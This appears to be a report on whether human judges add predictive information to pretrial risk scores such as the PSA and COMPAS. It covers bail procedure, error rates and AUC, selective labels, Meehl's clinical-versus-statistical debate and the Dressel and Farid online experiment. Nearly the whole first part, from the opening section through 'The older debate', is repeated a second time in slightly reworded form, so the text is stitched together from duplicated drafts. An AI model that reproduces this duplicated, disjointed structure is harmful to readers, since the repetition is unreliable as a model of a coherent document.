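# Do people add information to a pretrial risk score? Human and algorithmic prediction of re-arrest

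## Risk scores, re-arrest, and what it means to add information

A pretrial risk score is a number or category that a fixed formula computes from recorded facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions. It estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court, or to be arrested again, while the case is open. Such scores are common in the United States. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, cite a scan of local practice in which about two thirds of the surveyed counties reported using one.

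A judge receives the risk score as advice and makes the decision. When a person makes or confirms a decision using an algorithm's output as advice, the arrangement is said to have a human in the loop. One common reason for keeping the human is that a person may notice things a formula misses. Researchers have tested that idea on lay people online, on professionals, against the records of bail judges, and in randomised trials in courts. Their results disagree, partly because the tests measure different things.

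### A bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a person under arrest goes before a judge for a first appearance, often called a bail hearing. The judge decides whether to release the person while the case is pending, and on what conditions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* because they ran a randomised trial in the county. The mildest outcome is a signature bond, a signed promise to come back to court. The alternative is cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit before release. The law directs the judge to consider the risk that the person will miss court and the risk of new crime, along with other factors such as ties to the community. No court has found the person guilty at this point, so there is a consensus that jail before trial should be avoided unless those risks are high enough. In the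 first 1,891 cases the team analysed, the judge chose a signature bond about three times in four.

In roughly half of those cases, the judge had a printout with risk scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommended action. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn affidavit describing the incident that led to the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes mentioned the client's job or family in the area, or how long the client had lived there, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the incident or the criminal record. Much of the case for human judgement in bail depends on private information, meaning facts that the human has and the algorithm's inputs leave out.

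How much private information a judge has depends a good deal on the court. In the four Utah counties studied in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the judge makes the first decision from the file alone, without a live hearing or anyone speaking for the defendant or the state. The judge reads the charges and an affidavit of a paragraph or two, and can search the criminal record online. Beyond the record, the judge therefore knows little more than the arresting officer's short account. Pretrial decisions also usually take only a few minutes, according to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021).

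### The PSA and COMPAS

Two tools recur in this research. The simpler one is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which anyone with the defendant's record can calculate by hand. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded its development. Researchers built it using about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and then checked it on another 500,000, according to the *PSA Research Summary* (2021) from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool.

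The PSA uses nine factors: age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six items of criminal history. It does not use race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The initiative's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists all the points, and those for a new arrest are as follows.

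| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the arrest | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A total of 0 points converts to a score of 1, and a total of 9 or more converts to 6. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanor conviction gets 2 points for age, 3 for the charge and 1 for the conviction. Those 6 points convert to a score of 4. A 40-year-old with the same record gets 4 points and a score of 3. Both score 3 for risk of missing court, because age doesn't count toward that score.

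Each jurisdiction writes its own framework, known as a Decision Making Framework or Release Conditions Matrix, to turn the scores into a recommendation for the judge, such as release, bail or a level of supervision. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), courts, prosecutors and public defenders usually agree on the framework. Their choices reflect local policy, state law and the money available for supervision. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the 21-year-old at Risk Level 3 and the 40-year-old at Level 2, though another city could treat them alike. In New Orleans, a violence flag would move either of them up a level.

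So a recommendation combines a prediction with a policy, and a judge who rejects it may disagree with either. For example, a person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low on the PSA, but many jurisdictions advise the judge to consider stricter conditions anyway, according to the initiative's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*. A human decision against the tool's recommendation is called an override. Overrides are common. In Dane County, the judge overrode the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

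COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial package of scales that Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed in 1998. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) counts forty-one scales. Most describe a person's needs, such as housing or money troubles, and help staff plan supervision. A few are risk scales, which make predictions. The general recidivism scale is meant to predict whether a person will commit a new offence within two years, and it draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency.

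Outsiders cannot check the arithmetic as they can with the PSA. The guide gives the formula for violent recidivism as a weighted sum of five items, but prints the letter *w* in place of each weight. Even the number of inputs has been disputed. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) write in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that COMPAS uses up to 137 variables from a questionnaire, and they worry about typing errors in so many fields. Replying to an earlier critic who used the same figure, the company, equivant, wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that the great majority of the 137 are needs factors. A separate COMPAS scale for pretrial release has eight inputs.

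COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10. A 4 means that about 30% of the comparison group looks less risky and 60% looks more risky, not that the person has a 40% chance of re-arrest. The company labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In its guide, the company says it expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the software can't take into account. It encourages them to override the computed risk in those cases and write down why. Some judges stop relying on the scores. John Hurley, who oversaw most pretrial release hearings in Broward County, Florida, told the news organisation ProPublica that the scores had helped him when he was new to the job. "I haven't relied on COMPAS in a couple years," he said, in an article that Outlook India reprinted.

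### How well the scores predict

Judging accuracy requires knowing the base rate, the share of a group that the police re-arrest. This rate varies widely from place to place. Among released defendants, it was 16.5% in Thurston County, Washington, and 29.3% in Pierce County in the same state, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research*, which summarises studies of the tool. The rate is far lower for violent offences. When the base rate is low, accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a model predicts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) points out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95% of the time.

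Counting the two kinds of error separately is more informative. A false positive is a prediction of re-arrest for someone who is not re-arrested, and a false negative is a prediction of no re-arrest for someone who is. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed 7,214 Broward defendants for two years and treated any medium or high score as a prediction of re-arrest. Of the 3,963 people who were not re-arrested, 1,282 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 32%. Of the 3,251 who were, 1,216 had a low score, a false negative rate of 37%. (The false positive rate was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white ones, the finding that made COMPAS famous.) Raising the cut-off so that only high scores counted would reduce false positives but increase false negatives, and how many of each a court should accept is a question of values.

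The AUC, or area under the curve, does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person whom the police re-arrested was scored as riskier than a randomly chosen person whom they did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues covered 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

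Sources disagree about whether that is good. The review calls the tools' validity "good to excellent", by the conventions of its field. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that used to support the tools and now wants to abolish them, calls their output "very weak guesses". The scores do distinguish between higher-risk and lower-risk defendants. In New Jersey in 2018, 9% of released defendants with a PSA new-arrest score of 1 faced a new charge before trial, compared with 53% of those with a 6, the highest score. But nearly half of the highest-scoring group faced no new charge, and an AUC of 0.7 means that when a defendant who was re-arrested is paired with one who wasn't, the score fails to rank the re-arrested defendant higher in about three pairs out of ten. That leaves a lot of room for a human to add information, though it is unclear how much of what the score misses anyone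 could predict.

### What the data record

All of these figures concern re-arrest, which is an imperfect stand-in for new crime. Police never learn of many offences, and they arrest some people who have done nothing. For the PSA, a new arrest includes a citation or a summons. Records can also be incomplete. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), on the pretrial scale, notes that the developers could have missed felonies that some defendants committed outside the one Michigan county where they collected their data. Police also watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, which biases arrest records. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, who defend the tools, advise researchers to look at convictions, filed charges and people's own reports as well.

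Someone who knows where the police patrol most heavily could predict re-arrest better than the score without being any better at predicting who commits crimes. Studies measure re-arrest over different periods, from the months before trial to two years or longer, and some cases in later sections concern sentencing or prison instead of bail.

A harder problem, known as selective labels, is that courts can observe new arrests only among the defendants they release, so they never learn what jailed defendants would have done. In Fulton County, Georgia, 13,965 people stayed in jail for their whole pretrial period during a two-year study of the PSA, so none of them could be counted as re-arrested. The COMPAS pretrial scale has the same gap because its developers fitted it to 2,831 felony defendants, all of whom had been released at some point.

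Suppose a judge reads the affidavits closely and jails everyone whose affidavit alarms her. If her alarm is well founded, she has prevented arrests, and the people she releases are safer than their scores suggest. If it is groundless, the people she jailed would not have been re-arrested anyway. A researcher who sees only what the released defendants did can't tell whether she was right about the ones she jailed. Every comparison of real judges with algorithms has to work around this problem, and much of the debate over those studies is about whether the workaround succeeds.

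### Added information

Three questions about a judge and a risk score are easy to confuse: whether the judge predicts more accurately than the score, whether the judge knows something the score leaves out, and whether seeing the score improves the judge's final decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make similar distinctions, and observe that a tool that outperforms judges in isolation may still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

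A human forecast adds information to a risk score if it helps predict re-arrest when the score is already known. Let S be the score, H the human's forecast and Y the outcome, where Y = 1 if the defendant is re-arrested and Y = 0 if not. The human adds information if P(Y = 1 | S, H) differs from P(Y = 1 | S) for at least some defendants. In practice, this means comparing defendants with the same score and checking whether their re-arrest rates differ with the human's forecast.

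Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score, and the police later re-arrest 40 of them. If the score is the only information available, the best forecast for each defendant is 40%. One way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The gap is 0.6 for the 40 people who were re-arrested and 0.4 for the 60 who were not, so the Brier score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24.

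Forecaster A, who has read the affidavits, flags 50 of the 100 defendants as likely re-arrests. The police re-arrest 28 of those 50, and 12 of the 50 whom A did not flag. A has added information, because anyone who knows A's flags can replace the flat 40% forecast with 56% for the flagged half and 24% for the other, which lowers the Brier score to about 0.214. Forecaster B also flags 50 people, and the police re-arrest 20 of them and 20 of the rest. The re-arrest rate is 40% in both groups, so B's flags add no information, and the best forecast and the Brier score stay the same. Forecaster C repeats the tool's score for every defendant, so his forecasts are exactly as accurate as the tool's but also add no information. With real data the groups are small and uneven, and it takes formal tests to tell a forecaster like A from a lucky one like B. This report returns to those tests when it discusses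 why the cases differ.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the tool can still add information to it. Suppose the example also includes 300 defendants with a lower score, of whom the police re-arrest 30. If we have to turn the scores into yes-or-no predictions, we should predict "no re-arrest" for both groups, since the chance is below one half in each. That is right for 270 of the 300 and 60 of the 100, or 330 out of 400 (82.5%). Suppose that A ignores criminal records and flags half of the low-scoring group as well, 150 people, of whom the police re-arrest 15. She is right about 150 people in that group and 66 in the other, or 216 out of 400 (54%).

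But someone who follows the tool for the low scorers and A for the rest is right about 270 + 66 = 336 people, more than either A or the tool alone. This is called complementarity, which means that a human and an algorithm together predict or decide better than either does alone. The gain is only six people in 400, because A's knowledge helped with just a quarter of the defendants, but simply comparing A with the tool would not have shown it.

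A forecaster who beats a well-calibrated score must be adding information. A score is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it assigns a 40% chance of re-arrest, about 40% are re-arrested. If it is badly calibrated, a human can beat it just by knowing the local base rate, but simple recalibration could make the same correction. Courts that are new to the PSA face this problem because they do not know what failure rate each score corresponds to until they have collected their own data.

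Extra information improves a decision only if the judge gives it the right weight, and the judge may not. One obstacle is anchoring, in which people drift toward a number because they saw it first. A judge who starts from the score may adjust too little when the affidavit justifies a larger change. The decision also depends on more than the risk. Imai and colleagues, writing about the Utah trial, stress that a risk score predicts what will happen if the court does not intervene. It does not predict whether cash bail would change that, so a judge could forecast re-arrest perfectly and still impose bail where it does no good. Bail would prevent a new arrest for some defendants. Others would be re-arrested with or without it, or not re-arrested in either case, and for a few, bail might even bring about a new arrest.

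### The older debate

People have compared expert judgment with formulas for almost a century, beginning with parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s and picked out 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

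In 1928 Burgess compared his count with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man was unlikely to violate parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the psychiatrists and 86% for the count. Predictions that a violation was likely were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists and 51% for the count. So the count beat the better psychiatrist by one percentage point on the first measure and tied with the better one on the second. But it gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

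In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules predict better when both have the same data and the question has only a few possible answers. He concluded that the rule is seldom worse and often better, and this conclusion has held up well. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 comparisons. The formula did better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were about level in 48%, and the expert did clearly better in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) later reviewed 48 predictions and found that statistics did better in 52%, the two were about even in 38%, and the clinician did better in 10%.

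Recht thinks the way researchers set up the contest makes the result almost inevitable. If both sides have the same facts, and success means being right on average, then the best possible forecast for any set of facts is the past rate among people who share them, and a statistical rule calculates those rates. This account of the contest seems right to me. It also means the contest is limited evidence on whether people add information to a risk score, because both sides have the same facts.

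## Risk scores, re-arrest, and what it means to add information

A pretrial risk score is a number or category that a fixed formula computes from recorded facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions. It estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again while the case is open. Such scores are common in the United States. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a scan of local practice in which about two thirds of the surveyed counties reported using one.

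A judge makes the decision, using the score as advice. This is called having a human in the loop: a person makes or confirms a decision with advice from an algorithm. One common reason for keeping the human is that a person may notice things a formula misses. Researchers have tested this idea with lay people online, with professionals, against the records of real bail judges, and in randomised trials in courts. Their results disagree, partly because the tests measure different things.

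### A bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a person under arrest goes before a judge for a first appearance, often called a bail hearing. The judge decides whether to release the person while the case is pending, and on what conditions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this procedure and reports a randomised trial conducted there. The mildest outcome is a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. The alternative is cash bail, which requires the arrestee to deposit money before release. The law directs the judge to consider the risk that the person will miss court, the risk of new crime, and other factors such as ties to the community. Because no court has found the person guilty at this point, there is a consensus that jail before trial should be avoided unless those risks are high enough. The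 judge chose a signature bond in about three-quarters of the first 1,891 cases the team analysed.

In roughly half of those cases, the judge had a printout with risk scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommended action. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn affidavit about the incident that led to the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes told the judge how long the client had lived in the area, or about a job or family there. The prosecutor sometimes added details about the incident or the criminal record. Facts like these, which the human has but the algorithm's inputs leave out, are called private information. Much of the case for human judgement in bail rests on them.

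How much private information a judge has depends heavily on the court. In the four Utah counties studied in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the judge makes the first decision from the file alone, with no live hearing and nobody speaking for the defendant or the state. The judge reads the charges and an affidavit of a paragraph or two, and can search the criminal record online. Beyond the record, the judge therefore knows little more than the arresting officer's short account. Pretrial decisions also usually take only a few minutes, according to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021).

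### The PSA and COMPAS

Two tools recur in this research. The simpler one is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which anyone with the defendant's record can calculate by hand. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded its development. The researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions and then tested it on another 500,000, according to the *PSA Research Summary* (2021) from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool.

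The PSA has nine factors: age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six items of criminal history. It does not use race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The initiative's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists all the points. The points for a new arrest are as follows.

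| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the arrest | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A total of 0 points converts to a score of 1, and a total of 9 or more converts to 6. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanor conviction gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points, which converts to a score of 4. A 40-year-old with the same record gets 4 points and a score of 3. Both get a 3 on the score for missing court, which doesn't count age.

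Each jurisdiction writes its own framework, known as a Decision Making Framework or Release Conditions Matrix, for turning the scores into a recommendation such as release, bail or a level of supervision. Courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendations together, as *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains, and their choices usually reflect local policy, state law and the resources available for supervision. Another city could treat the 21-year-old and the 40-year-old alike, but the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the 21-year-old at Risk Level 3 and the 40-year-old at Level 2. A violence flag would move either of them up a level.

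So a recommendation combines a prediction with a policy, and a judge who rejects it may disagree with either. For example, according to the initiative's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a person with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low on the PSA, but many jurisdictions advise the judge to consider stricter conditions anyway. A human decision that goes against the tool's recommendation is called an override. Overrides are common. In Dane County, the judge overrode the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

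COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial product first developed in 1998 by Northpointe, now called equivant. It contains forty-one scales, according to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). Most describe a person's needs, such as housing or money troubles, and help staff plan supervision. A few predict risk. The general recidivism scale is meant to predict a new offence within two years and draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency.

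Outsiders cannot check the arithmetic of COMPAS as they can with the PSA. The guide prints the formula for violent recidivism as a weighted sum of five items, but gives each weight only as the letter *w*. The number of inputs is also in dispute. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) write that COMPAS uses up to 137 variables from a questionnaire, and worry about typing errors in so many fields. The company, equivant, had already responded to an earlier critic who used the same figure. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, it insisted that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that the great majority of the 137 are needs factors. COMPAS also has a separate scale for pretrial release, with eight inputs.

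COMPAS scores rank people from 1 to 10 against a comparison group. A 4 means that about 30% of the group looks less risky and 60% looks riskier, not that the person has a 40% chance of re-arrest. The company labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In its guide, the company says it expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the software can't account for, and encourages them to override it in those cases and record why. John Hurley, a judge who oversaw most pretrial release hearings in Broward County, Florida, told reporters that the scores had helped him when he was new to the job. "I haven't relied on COMPAS in a couple years," he said, in an article that Outlook India reprinted.

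### How well the scores predict

Judging the accuracy of predictions requires knowing the base rate, the share of a group that the police re-arrest. This rate varies a lot from place to place. Among released defendants in Washington state, it was 16.5% in Thurston County and 29.3% in Pierce County, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research*, which summarises studies of the tool. The rate is far lower for violent offences. When the base rate is low, the share of correct predictions is a poor measure of how well a model predicts. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95% of the time.

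It is more informative to count the two kinds of error separately. A false positive is a prediction of re-arrest for someone who is not re-arrested, and a false negative is a prediction of no re-arrest for someone who is. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed 7,214 Broward defendants for two years and treated any medium or high score as a prediction of re-arrest. Of the 3,963 people without a new arrest, 1,282 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 32%. Of the 3,251 people with a new arrest, 1,216 had a low score, a false negative rate of 37%. The false positive rate was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, the finding that made COMPAS famous. Raising the cut-off so that only high scores counted as predictions of re-arrest would reduce false positives but increase false negatives, and how many of each a court should accept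 is a question of values.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a score ranks people by risk, without requiring a cut-off. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested as riskier than a randomly chosen person who was not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues covered 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

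The reviewers call the tools' validity "good to excellent" by the conventions of their field, while the Pretrial Justice Institute, which used to support the tools and now wants to abolish them, calls their output "very weak guesses", in a statement that Desmarais, Monahan and Austin quote in order to rebut it. The scores do separate people by risk. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that in New Jersey in 2018, 9% of released defendants with a PSA new-arrest score of 1 faced a new charge before trial, against 53% of those with a 6. But nearly half of the people in the highest-risk category faced no new charge, and an AUC of 0.7 means that if we pair a person who is re-arrested with one who isn't, the score fails to rank the re-arrested person higher about three times in ten. This leaves a lot of room for a human to add information, though how much of what the score misses anyone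 could know in advance is a separate question.

### What the data record

All of these figures concern re-arrest, which is an imperfect stand-in for new crime. Police never learn of many offences, and they arrest some people who have done nothing. For the PSA, a new arrest includes a citation or a summons. Records are also incomplete. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), on the pretrial scale, notes that the developers could have missed felonies that some defendants committed outside the one Michigan county where they collected their data. Police also watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, which biases arrest records. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, who defend the tools, advise researchers to look at convictions, filed charges and people's own reports as well.

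Someone who knows where the police patrol most heavily could predict re-arrest better than the score does without knowing anything more about who commits crimes. Studies measure re-arrest over different periods, from the months before trial to two years, and some cases in later sections concern sentencing or prison instead of bail.

A harder problem, called selective labels, is that a court learns whether a released defendant is arrested again but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. During a two-year study of the PSA in Fulton County, Georgia, 13,965 people stayed in jail for their whole pretrial period, so the count of new arrests could not include them. The COMPAS pretrial scale has the same gap because its developers fitted it to 2,831 felony defendants who had all been released at some point.

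A judge might read the affidavits closely and jail everyone whose affidavit alarms her. Researchers can see re-arrests only among the defendants she releases, so they cannot tell whether jailing the others prevented arrests or whether those defendants would not have been re-arrested anyway. Every comparison of real judges with algorithms has to find some way around this problem, and much of the argument over those studies is about whether the solution works.

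### Added information

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a judge predicts re-arrest more accurately than a risk score, whether the judge knows something the score leaves out, and whether the final decision improves when the judge has both that knowledge and the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make similar distinctions and observe that a tool may outperform judges when each works alone, yet fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

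A human judgement adds information if it helps predict the outcome when we already know the risk score. Let S be the score, H the human's forecast and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 for a re-arrest and Y = 0 for none. Formally, the human adds information if P(Y = 1 | S, H) differs from P(Y = 1 | S) for at least some defendants. In practice, we compare defendants who have the same score and check whether their re-arrest rates vary with the human's forecast.

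Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score, and the police later re-arrest 40 of them. Given only the score, the best forecast for each defendant is 40%. One way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for re-arrest, 0 for no re-arrest), so lower is better. The gap is 0.6 for the 40 people who are re-arrested and 0.4 for the other 60, so the Brier score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24.

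Forecaster A, who has read the affidavits, flags 50 of the 100 defendants as likely re-arrests. The police re-arrest 28 of those 50 and 12 of the other 50. Anyone who knows A's flags can replace the flat 40% forecast with 56% for the flagged half and 24% for the rest, which lowers the Brier score to about 0.214, so A has added information. Forecaster B also flags 50 people, and the police re-arrest 20 of them and 20 of the rest. Because the rate is 40% in both groups, B's flags add no information, and the best forecast and its Brier score stay the same. Forecaster C repeats the tool's score for every defendant, so his forecasts are exactly as accurate as the tool's but also add no information. In real data the groups are small and uneven, and it takes formal tests, discussed later, to distinguish a forecaster who adds information from one who got lucky.

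A forecaster who is less accurate than the tool can still add information to it. We can extend the example with another 300 defendants who have a lower score, of whom the police re-arrest 30. If we have to turn the scores into yes-or-no predictions, we should predict "no re-arrest" in both groups, since the chance of re-arrest is below one half in each. That is right for 270 of the 300 and 60 of the 100, or 330 out of 400. If A ignores criminal records and also flags 150 people in the low-scoring group, of whom the police re-arrest 15, she is right about 150 people in that group and 66 in the other, or 216 in all. So the tool is right 82.5% of the time and A is right 54% of the time.

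But someone who follows the tool for the low scorers and A for the rest is right about 270 + 66 = 336 people, more than either gets right alone. This is called complementarity, which means that a human and an algorithm together predict or decide better than either does alone. The gain is only six people in 400, because A's knowledge helped with just a quarter of the defendants. Simply comparing A's overall accuracy with the tool's would not have shown this gain.

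A forecaster who does beat a well-calibrated score must be adding information. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the people it gives a 40% chance of re-arrest are arrested again. A human can beat a badly calibrated score just by knowing the local base rate, but a simple statistical adjustment could make the same correction. Courts that are new to the PSA face this problem because they do not know what failure rate each score corresponds to until they have collected their own data.

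Extra information may not improve a judge's decision, because the judge may give it the wrong weight. People tend to anchor on the first number they see, so a judge who starts from the score may move too little from it when the affidavit calls for more. The decision also depends on more than risk. Imai and colleagues, writing about the Utah trial, stress that a risk score predicts what will happen if the court does not intervene. It does not predict whether cash bail would change that. Bail would prevent a new arrest for some defendants and make no difference for others, who would be re-arrested either way or not at all. It could also cause a new arrest. A judge could therefore predict re-arrest perfectly and still impose bail where it does no good.

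### The older debate

Researchers have been comparing expert judgment with formulas for almost a century, and parole was one of the first subjects. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s and picked out 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

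In 1928 Burgess compared his count with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' predictions that a man was unlikely to violate parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, and the count's were right 86% of the time. Their predictions that a violation was likely were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the count's were right 51% of the time. The count was at most slightly more accurate than the better psychiatrist on each measure, but it gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

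In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules predict better when both have the same data and the question has only a few possible answers. He concluded that the rule is seldom worse and often better, and that conclusion has held up well. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 such comparisons. The rule was ahead by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were about level in 48%, and the expert was clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 48 predictions and found that the rule did better in 52%, the two were about even in 38%, and the clinician did better in 10%.

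Recht thinks the result is close to inevitable, given the terms of the contest. If both sides have the same facts, and success means being right on average, then the best possible forecast for any set of facts is the rate among people who share them, and a statistical rule estimates those rates. The argument is sound for the contest as Meehl defined it, but that contest excludes information that only one side has. The percentages in the two reviews also only compare the expert with the formula, and don't measure how much the expert's opinion would have added to the formula's forecast.

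Meehl knew that experts sometimes have a fact the formula lacks. Suppose a table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Someone who knows about the leg will rightly drop the forecast to nearly zero. Researchers still use "broken leg" for a rare fact that should overrule a formula, and an affidavit may well contain one. But judges also come across many things that only look like broken legs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count a defendant's demeanour among the cues that can strike a judge forcefully but predict very little. Meehl proposed collecting the cases in which an expert's hunch departed from the formula, however the expert arrived at it, and checking how they turned out.

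## Lay people against COMPAS in Broward County, Florida

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, her thesis adviser at Dartmouth College, published a modern version of Meehl's contest, with COMPAS as the formula and paid online participants in place of the experts. Dressel (2017) began the project in her undergraduate thesis, *Accuracy and Racial Biases of Recidivism Prediction Instruments*, because there was no up-to-date comparison of human and algorithmic predictions of reoffending. The published paper, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

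### The experiment

Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 Broward cases that ProPublica had collected, and divided them into 20 sets of 50. They recruited 400 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 20 workers judged each set. For each defendant, the workers read a short paragraph giving the defendant's sex and age, the current charge and what it means, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanor, the number of earlier convictions, and any juvenile charges. They then answered yes or no to the question "Do you think this defendant will commit a crime within 2 years?" *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues, 2020) reprints the wording.

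After each answer, workers saw whether they were right and how accurate they had been so far. Workers earned $1 for the 50 cases and another $5 if they got more than 65% right. A second group of 400 read the same vignettes with the defendant's race added.

The average worker was right 62% of the time, against 65.2% for COMPAS. Bansak (2018) reanalysed the data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and found that individual workers' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. The median was 64%, so at least half of the workers missed the bonus.

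Dressel and Farid then took a majority vote among the 20 workers who had judged each defendant. The vote was right 67.0% of the time without race and 66.5% with it. This comparison between COMPAS and groups of 20 produced the headlines about software doing no better than random people. Voting helps because the majority often corrects one worker's mistake. COMPAS was more accurate than individual workers by a small but statistically significant margin, as Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. The individual comparison is more relevant to the courtroom because a bail hearing has one judge.

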